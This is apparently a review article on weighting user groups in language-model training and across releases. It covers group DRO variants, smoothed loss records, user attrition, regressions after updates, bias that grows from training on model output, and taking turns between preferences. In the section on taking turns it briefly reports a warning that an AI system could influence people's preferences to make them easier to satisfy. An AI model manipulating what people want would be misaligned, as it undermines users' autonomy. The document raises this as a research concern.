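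Srewa and colleagues said they aimed to balance the groups' accumulated histories, which is close to the idea of equal totals. But they evaluated the results by how similar the groups' rewards were on the same answers and by average and lowest scores. A group could do badly for most of the training and well at the end without lowering either measure.

### Math problems grouped by difficulty

Prompt-GDRO, a method from Panaganti and colleagues, sorts math problems into ten groups by difficulty and moves a problem between groups as the model gets better or worse at solving it. The model writes four solutions to each problem and learns from the differences between their rewards. The method multiplies a problem's effect on the update by a factor that depends on its group and is capped at 15.

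The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,100 problems. The table shows pass@8, the percentage of test problems that a model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Model size | Equal weights | Prompt-GDRO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 | 9.74% |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 | 13.13% |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 | 8.96% |

In percentage points, the gains are 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6. These are large improvements for a change of weights, though the figures come from each run's best checkpoint, and picking the best of many noisy results tends to inflate every run's score. A second method by the same team kept the weights equal and gave some levels more attempts per problem, with the average number of attempts unchanged. Its gains were 10.64%, 10.59% and 9.20%. So the model benefits when training concentrates on certain problems, whether through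 weights or through extra attempts.

Early in training, the weights favored levels with a higher success rate than the typical problem had, and the paper's summary chart shows them concentrating on problems that the model solved in roughly 60 to 90% of recent checks. Such problems can be more useful for training than the hardest ones, because if all four attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward and the model has no difference to learn from. But if the groups were people, a rule like this could favor those the model already served fairly well over those it served worst.

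Prompt-GDRO uses past results in two ways. It assigns each problem to a level based on that problem's recent results, and it keeps a smoothed average of each level's losses, in which the latest step counts for 12%. Because problems move between levels, neither the levels nor the averages show how the model treated a fixed group.

The closest test of the smoothing is a small experiment by Panaganti and colleagues on MATH, a set of competition problems. With equal weights, the model solved 34% of problems in its worst group on the first attempt. A more standard form of group DRO raised this to 37.7%, and the smoothed version raised it to 39.6%. The standard form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the smoothed version spread its weight across about 24. But the smoothed version also corrects for how common each group is, so smoothing alone may not explain the extra two points.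 Standard group DRO also has a longer memory than the smoothed version, so if memory explains the difference, the result favors a shorter memory.

The researchers say that they haven't yet tested all the method's components separately and that the smoothing length is among the settings that need more work. Unusually, they tracked the levels throughout training. At step 605, about 45% of problems were still in the lowest level for the smallest model, while the largest had almost none left there by step 430. These figures show how fast each model learned, but not whether it would have learned more slowly without the record.

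### Removing one record and keeping another

Fodeh and colleagues are the only team to report a run with part of the memory removed. Their models label messages between patients and clinicians by quoting each relevant phrase and assigning it one of nine codes, such as giving information or taking part in a decision. The groups are the codes, the most common of which appears 930 times in the data and the rarest 26.

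STaR-DRO uses smoothing, scaling and zero weights to produce a weight for each code, then turns that weight into a multiplier. The multiplier is 1 for a code with an equal share of the weight or less, and higher for a code with more. With nine codes and a ceiling of 10, a weight of 0.20 gives a multiplier of 2.6, while a weight of 0.05 gives 1.

Fodeh and colleagues' method divides the weighted losses by the sum of the multipliers. If a batch has one example with a multiplier of 2.6 and another with a multiplier of 1, the easy example's share of the update falls from 50% to 28%. They present the method as a way to help hard groups without suppressing easier ones. The multipliers do limit how far the easier groups can fall behind, but those groups still get a smaller share of the update when hard groups get more weight.

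Across four Llama models, history-based weights lowered the average validation loss per code by 21.3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning and by 14.8% compared with group DRO. The largest model (70 billion parameters) improved on all nine codes compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and its loss on the code for patients' side of the partnership fell by half, from 0.496 to 0.247. Across eight models from three families, the loss fell in 70 of 72 combinations of model and code.

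Label accuracy improved less, by about 1.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning, on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed and wrong labels. The loss covers the whole output, including brackets and field names, so it can fall without any label changing. The researchers report losses for each code but accuracy only for all codes combined, so it isn't clear which codes the model got right more often.

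The test of separate components used Llama-3.2-3B. Rare codes have fewer than 50 examples here and common ones at least 100.

| Version | Loss, all codes | Loss, rare codes | Loss, common codes | Change in code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.328 | 0.313 | 0.358 | 0 |
| Group DRO | 0.301 | 0.286 | 0.332 | −2.1 |
| STaR-DRO | 0.293 | 0.286 | 0.309 | +1.1 |
| Without smoothed losses | 0.310 | 0.298 | 0.335 | +0.1 |
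| Without scaling | 0.319 | 0.308 | 0.341 | +0.3 |
| Without limited multipliers | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.346 | −0.6 |

Removing the smoothed losses undid about half of the improvement in loss and nearly all of the improvement in the code score. This is the best evidence from the three projects that a record of past results can help. But the experiment didn't test a version with no record at all. Without smoothing, the method loses its short record of past losses but keeps a long one, because it still adds each new loss signal to the weights from the previous step.

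Small batches may explain why smoothing helped so much. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on three examples at a time, so most of the nine codes would have been missing from a typical batch, and a single odd example could determine the estimate for a code. With larger batches, current losses would be more reliable and smoothing would help less. The effect of smoothing was also no larger than that of an ordinary training setting. Removing it raised the average loss by 0.017, while increasing weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the loss on every code by 0.016 to 0.068.

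STaR-DRO's advantage in loss over group DRO was almost entirely on common codes, while rare codes did equally well under both. One explanation is that the common codes were also harder, with a loss of 0.358 under ordinary fine-tuning against 0.313 for the rare ones. Another is that the method's running totals favor common codes. By its formulas, a code's total grows by about 1 when the code appears in a batch, or somewhat more if the code is hard, and by nothing when it is absent. A code that appears in half the batches would therefore build up a much larger total than an equally hard code that appears in a tenth of them. Panaganti and colleagues designed their scoring to avoid this kind of bias. For a developer with one dominant language and many small ones, the bias could turn a rule for helping neglected groups into one that mostly helps the dominant group.

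### What a record adds to a noisy measurement

The smoothed records in all three methods are short.

| Method | Latest result's share of the record | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| *APPA* | 20% | 3.1 rounds |
| Prompt-GDRO | 12% | 5.4 steps |
| STaR-DRO | 30% at first, falling to 3% | 1.9 batches containing the code, rising to 23 |

Records this short can't do much to make up for the early part of a run, but they help reduce noise. If the latest result accounts for a share $a$ of the record, and the errors in different rounds are independent, smoothing multiplies the variance of the error by $a/(2-a)$. With a share of 20%, the variance falls to one ninth, as it would if each round measured nine times as many answers. With 12%, it falls to about one sixteenth.

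The difference is large enough to matter for the weights. Suppose two groups are equally well served, but estimates of each group's average reward from a single batch are typically off by 0.03. With *APPA*'s temperature, a memoryless version would typically give one group about 1.5 times the other's weight because of this error alone. Smoothing reduces the ratio to about 1.15.

The researchers themselves also give noise as the reason for using the record. *APPA* uses smoothing to keep passing fluctuations from dominating the weights, Fodeh and colleagues want a steadier estimate of which groups are persistently hard, and Panaganti and colleagues treat the record as an estimate of current losses. In 2026, none of them justified the record as compensation for earlier steps or measured whether it made learning faster, for example by counting the steps that the same rule needs to reach a given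 score with and without it.

A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. A team would train the same model in three ways, several times each:

1. with weights based on the current batch alone,
2. with weights based on a smoothed record,
3. with weights based on current results alone, but measured on nine times as many answers.

The team would have to tune the temperature separately for each version, because weights should respond less strongly to noisy estimates. If the second version beat the first and only matched the third, the record would be an easier substitute for better measurement. If it beat the third as well, past results would contain something useful that current results don't, such as which groups still need extra weight after losses are equal to keep them equal. Adding a fourth version with undiscounted totals would show whether old results still help after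 hundreds of steps.

Even that experiment could only show which rule produces the best finished model. To find out whether weighting groups by the model's past performance evens out what they receive over time, researchers would have to give users successive versions of the model and add up each group's results across all of them.

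## Priority across successive releases

How well one release serves a group affects the training of the next. If a model serves a group badly, some members stop using it. The developer loses the conversations and ratings they would have supplied, and so has less data about that group for training the next model.

### How a badly served group shrinks

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled this feedback. If $\lambda_{g,t}$ is the number of people in group $g$ who use release $t$, then

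$$\lambda_{g,t+1} = \lambda_{g,t}\,\nu\big(L_g(\theta_t)\big) + b_g.$$

Here $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises, and $b_g$ is the number of newcomers. The developer trains each release to minimize the average loss over its current users.

Suppose a model has one setting, $\theta$, for how detailed its answers are. Group 1 wants 0, group 2 wants 1, and each group's loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and what the group wants. The average loss is then lowest when $\theta$ equals group 2's share of users. Suppose also that the fraction of a group that leaves equals its loss, so 16% leave at a loss of 0.16, and that each group gains 100 newcomers per release.

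| Release | Group 1 users | Group 2 users | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 604 | 356 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 621 | 315 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 651 | 276 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 693 | 240 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

If this continues, group 2 will shrink towards the 100 newcomers who arrive before each release and leave after it. This can happen even if the groups start out equal. Two groups of 400 users would stay that size, but if group 1 gets ahead by 20 users, its lead will be 25 by the next release and keep growing. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that equal groups are unstable whenever serving one group better hurts the others enough, relative to how readily users leave. In their simulation, two groups started with the same size and similar accuracy, but in most runs chance differences built up until one group rapidly lost accuracy after about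 300 rounds.

A developer who minimizes the highest group loss would instead set $\theta$ to 0.5 in every release. Both groups then have a loss of 0.25, group 2 stays at 400 users, and group 1 falls towards 400. This is worse for group 1 and for a developer who wants as many users as possible. By the fifth release there are 863 users instead of 933, and the difference keeps growing.

### What robust training guarantees

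Hashimoto and colleagues' method doesn't require the developer to know who belongs to which group. It covers every reweighting of the current data within a set distance of the actual mix, and minimizes the highest average loss among them. A distance of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ is large enough to include the reweighting that counts only one group, for any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of users. At that distance, the method therefore minimizes an upper limit on the loss of every such group. In practice, it ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and penalizes the square of any excess above it.

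The guarantee covers one round at a time. It carries over to the next round only if each group supplies enough of the newcomers and the limit on the group's loss is low enough to keep the group from shrinking below the assumed share. Hashimoto and colleagues say this condition is hard to verify in practice. The limit can also be much higher than any group's actual loss. If a generally well-served group includes a few people with very high losses, the method may concentrate on them instead of on a worse-served group.

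In the simulation, robust training kept accuracy at about 80%. The researchers also hired people to retype tweets in African-American or standard American English with autocomplete. For the tweets in African-American English, which were the minority, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the other tweets. The researchers calculated later rounds from these answers, so no participant used successive releases and decided whether to stay.

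Robust training does not track how well earlier releases served each group. The risk that users leave is a strong reason to help a badly served group early, but it gives no reason to keep favoring the group once the model serves it well. Past group sizes do matter, however. A developer who weights groups by their current number of users would count group 2 as 240 people at the fifth release, although it had 400 before bad service drove users away. The developer could correct for this by keeping a record of past group sizes.

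Later research suggests that equal treatment in each round may not be enough to keep a group from leaving. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues, 2024) reports that *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that decisions can meet a statistical standard of fairness and still shrink a minority group until it disappears.

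Puranik and colleagues study whether favoring a small group makes it grow. In their model, several universities slightly favor applicants from an under-represented group, and admitting more of them encourages more to apply later. If the group's scores have the same distribution as other applicants' scores, its share of applicants reaches the universities' target. But if only some of the admitted students become role models, universities that don't coordinate can reduce the group's share. A developer who gives a group extra weight to win back its users should therefore check whether they return.

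### Are the gaps between languages closing?

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on 30 languages. Translation quality closely followed each language's share of public web text, with a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale, but the disadvantage of languages with little text is narrowing with successive releases. We would expect small languages to fall further behind with each release if attrition were the main influence on how well models serve different languages. One likely reason this isn't happening in translation is that developers get most of their text in a language from the web, and that text remains available when users of a chatbot leave.

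The remaining gaps are large. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages. The best model with openly available parameters scored 21.7 percentage points lower on average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more text. The choice of model also mattered more in the languages with less text. Scores for the middle half of the models spanned 8.5 points in English and 44.4 points in Zulu, so switching models is much riskier for a Zulu speaker than for an English speaker.

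The model with the best English score isn't necessarily the best for everybody. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score and the largest gap between English and other languages. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower in English, but their scores dropped less in other languages. These comparisons are between different companies' models, so they don't show whether any one company's updates widened its own gap.

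### Updates that take something away

An update can improve a model on average and still make it fail at tasks it used to handle. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines six updates to open models released between 2023 and 2025. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points. In five of them, the old versions had each solved between 121 and 296 of the same 500 programming problems, and each new version failed on 17 to 40 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

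Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. No single warning sign worked for every task and update, and only one of the cases they discuss in detail produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Net gains are difficult because the old model also gets some requests wrong that the new one would get right.

They didn't check whether the newly wrong answers fell mainly on particular groups of users. Two other papers suggest that this sometimes happens. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that an image classifier is most likely to start making mistakes on familiar images when an update adds new categories. *MuBench* (2025), a test of 61 languages, found that models built for particular groups of languages did better on those languages but often worse on others.

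Park and Kim (2024), in *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting*, explain why an update can damage one group's results and leave another's intact. They study classifiers that learn new categories in stages and keep only a few examples of the old ones. After a small training step on a new example $d$, with loss $\ell_d$, an old group's loss is approximately

$$L_g(\theta_{t+1}) \approx L_g(\theta_t) - \eta\,\nabla L_g(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell_d(\theta_t).$$

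If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the old group's loss rises. In one of Park and Kim's examples, a model that knows two categories learns a third that resembles the second. The third category's gradient is at 127° to the second's and 88° to the first's, so training on the third makes the model forget the second and hardly affects the first.

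Park and Kim give less weight to new examples that do this kind of damage. Suppose groups B and C have losses of 1.0 and 1.2, the step size is 0.1, and the new material contains equal numbers of two types of example. The first type's gradient has a dot product of 2 with B's gradient and −3 with C's. The second type's has a dot product of 1 with both. Weighting the two types equally lowers B's loss to 0.85 but raises C's to 1.30. Setting the first type's weight to zero lowers both losses, to 0.95 and 1.15, but the model then learns nothing from half of the new material.

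Their algorithm chooses weights that balance the gaps between groups against the loss on the new material. They report a better combination of fairness and accuracy than earlier methods achieved. The approximation is poor at the start of each stage, when the new categories are completely unfamiliar. The method needs examples from the old groups but doesn't require information about how well earlier versions served them.

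### Bias that grows with each update

The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) highlights three studies of fairness over repeated updates. One is the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues. In another, accuracy gaps between race and age groups grew over ten generations of models. The third, in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), is an experiment with news articles.

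Wang and colleagues trained models to continue left-leaning and right-leaning American news articles. The first training set had 3,000 left-leaning articles and 2,000 right-leaning ones. They then made three updates, reducing the left-leaning share each time to imitate users who leave because the model serves them badly. The updates used either real text or text written by the previous model. They also compared updating the latest model with retraining the original base model each time. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier labeled right-leaning, on a test set where an unbiased model should score about 50.

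| | Before the updates | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model, real text | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Latest model, model-written text | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Base model, real text | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 |
| Base model, model-written text | 55.9 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

The left-leaning share of the data fell in the same way in all four rows. With real text, bias rose by only 4 or 5 points. With model-written text, it rose by 9 points when the researchers restarted from the base model and by more than 15 when they kept updating the latest one. In this experiment, training a model on its own output raised bias more than the shrinking share of data did, especially when each model inherited its predecessor's parameters. The researchers set the reductions in advance, so the results don't show whether dissatisfied users leave or how quickly.

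Ordinary tests can miss this kind of change. While the share of right-leaning continuations rose from 56% to 71%, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.2% to 56.5%. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) also found that bias grew before standard measures of language modeling showed much damage. But Wang and colleagues' measure of whether the text made sense clearly dropped at the first update, so a developer tracking it would have had an early warning.

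A shrinking gap isn't always good news either. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own solutions to easy and hard math problems. The gap in accuracy between the two types narrowed, but overall accuracy fell. This would look like progress in a service record that contained only the gaps between groups.

In the news experiment, keeping the original data and all later data in the training set slowed the growth of bias but didn't reverse it. The best remedy was to generate several continuations of each article, favor those that were coherent and close to the original, and draw more of them from the disadvantaged group. Both remedies change the training data without using a record of how well earlier models served anyone.

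### When to take turns

A series of releases might suit everybody even if no single release can. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, describe this as *temporal pluralism*, in which a system reflects different people's values at different times. They score such a system with the framework from their earlier paper, *Remembering to Be Fair*.

The paper's example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how many times each friend has had their preferred food since the start, and the final score is the product of all these counts. With only two friends and twenty dinners, the score is 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500 if each friend gets their preference at five of the first ten dinners and five of the last ten. If the first friend gets eight of the first ten and two of the last ten, the score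 is 8 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 1,600. If the first friend gets all of the first ten and the second friend gets all of the last ten, the score is zero. Each friend ends with ten preferred dinners in all three cases, so the score is higher when the friends take shorter turns.

Taking turns is better than a steady compromise when people value the compromise less than the average of their best and worst outcomes. Suppose two groups each rate their own preferred style of answer 10 and the other group's style 2. Taking turns gives both an average of 6, which is better than a mixture of the two styles if they rate the mixture 4, but worse if they rate it 7. Taking turns is likely to be better for choices such as which of two formats a document should use, since half of each format would be useless to everybody. For the level of detail in an answer, people may be quite happy with something in between.

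This comparison leaves out several drawbacks of taking turns. People have to adjust whenever the default changes, and some will need the model most when it is another group's turn. Others will leave before their own turn comes. In the earlier example of the model with one setting, alternating between 0 and 1 would give each group an average loss of 0.5, twice the loss under the compromise. In each release, whichever group was not favored would have a loss of 1, which would drive away all of its current users.

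Taking turns works much better for improvements than for defaults. If a developer improves Portuguese in March and Swahili in April, Portuguese speakers normally keep their improvement. If the developer makes default answers short in March and long in April, people who like short answers lose that default in April. The voting rules that share out monthly fixes are therefore easier to justify than a default that keeps changing.

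Klassen and colleagues also warn that AI systems can influence what people want. Groups with similar preferences are easier to satisfy, so a system designed to satisfy everybody over time could have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike. Fixed turns give the system less opportunity to do this than a score it can raise by changing what people want.

### One group through five releases

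To compare ways of responding to bad service, suppose two groups of 1,000 people each rate every release from 0 to 10. Group 1 rates the first four releases 8. Group 2 rates the first three 5 and, after the developer fixes the problem, rates the fourth 8. Before the fifth release, 500 members of group 2 leave and 500 newcomers replace them. The developer must then set each group's weight for the fifth release. We assume that a group with weight $w$ will rate it $\sqrt{2w}$ points higher than the fourth, so equal weights of 1/2 would raise both ratings to 9.

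| Response | Group 2's weight | Group 1's rating | Group 2's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50% | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Full memory, mild formula | 58% | 8.91 | 9.08 |
| Full memory, steep formula | 90% | 8.44 | 9.35 |
| Discounted memory | 55% | 8.95 | 9.05 |
| Guaranteed average of 7 | 60% | 8.89 | 9.10 |
| Remedy outside training | 50% | 9.00 | 9.00 |

The rule with no memory weights groups in inverse proportion to their latest ratings, and the mild formula uses their average ratings instead. The steep formula is *APPA*'s exponential formula, with ratings divided by ten. Discounted memory uses the mild formula with a past discount factor of 0.5. For the guarantee, a virtual queue tracks how far group 2 has fallen below 7, and group 2's weight is proportional to 10 plus the queue's length. Group 1's queue is empty. Group 2's queue reached 6 after three releases and fell to 5 after the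 fourth.

**Full memory** compensates people very slowly. Each person who used the first three releases lost 9 points compared with group 1. The mild formula gives them back 0.08 points in the fifth release, so making up the loss would take about 114 releases even if the weights stayed the same. The steep formula would take about 26, but each member of group 1 would lose more than half a point in the fifth release alone. Under either formula, half of the benefit goes to newcomers and none goes to the 500 people who left.

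Discounted memory takes less from group 1, but it doesn't match what happened. A factor of 0.5 gives the first release a quarter of the weight of the third, although the same people used both and lost the same amount each time. Because half of the group left at once, it would be more accurate to halve the shortfall from each of the three bad releases.

**A guaranteed minimum** can apply to the average or to each release. A guaranteed average of 7 still gives group 2 priority after the repair, until five more ratings of 8 bring its average up to 7. A minimum of 7 per release gives group 2 no priority in the fifth release, because the model already meets it. But it would have prevented the problem if the developer had held back the first release until group 2 rated it at least 7 in testing. Group 1 would then have had to wait for a model that already served it well.

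**A remedy outside training**, such as a refund, is the only response in the table that can reach the people who left. They still have a claim to compensation after the repair in the fourth release, and the developer can pay each of the 1,000 original users in proportion to how long they used the bad releases. A refund is less useful if people used the model for free or if the developer can't identify them. An account credit would help some of the free users who stayed.

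Newcomers also make it harder to tell whether the model has improved. Suppose the early members of group 2 rate the fifth release 9, but the newcomers have different needs and rate it 7. The group's average is 8, the same as before, although everyone who stayed is better off. Pu and colleagues recommend testing each version on a fixed reference population as well as on its current users, which would separate a change in the model from a change in who uses it.

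The tests may also change between releases. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines how translation errors and evaluation details distort comparisons between languages. On a test where models scored above 90% in English, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to do 15.2% worse in French and GPT-5 17.6% worse. Gaps that large are surprising because French has so much training text.

Suppose the ratings in the example came from a test like this. If translation errors had lowered group 2's scores on the first three releases, and the developer corrected them before the fourth, the model may never have served the group badly. A rule with full memory would keep compensating group 2 for mistakes in the test, while a rule with no memory would be unaffected. But if the new test was too easy and group 2's true rating was still 5, the rule with no memory would cut the group's weight from 62% to 50%, while the mild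 formula with full memory would cut it only to 58%. A developer can find out which happened by running the old releases on the new test, if it has kept them.

The record also helps predict problems. If the fifth release fails group 2 again, a rule based only on current ratings won't respond until people have already used that release. After three bad releases, the developer has good reason to test the next one more thoroughly on group 2 before shipping it, even if both groups get equal weight in training.
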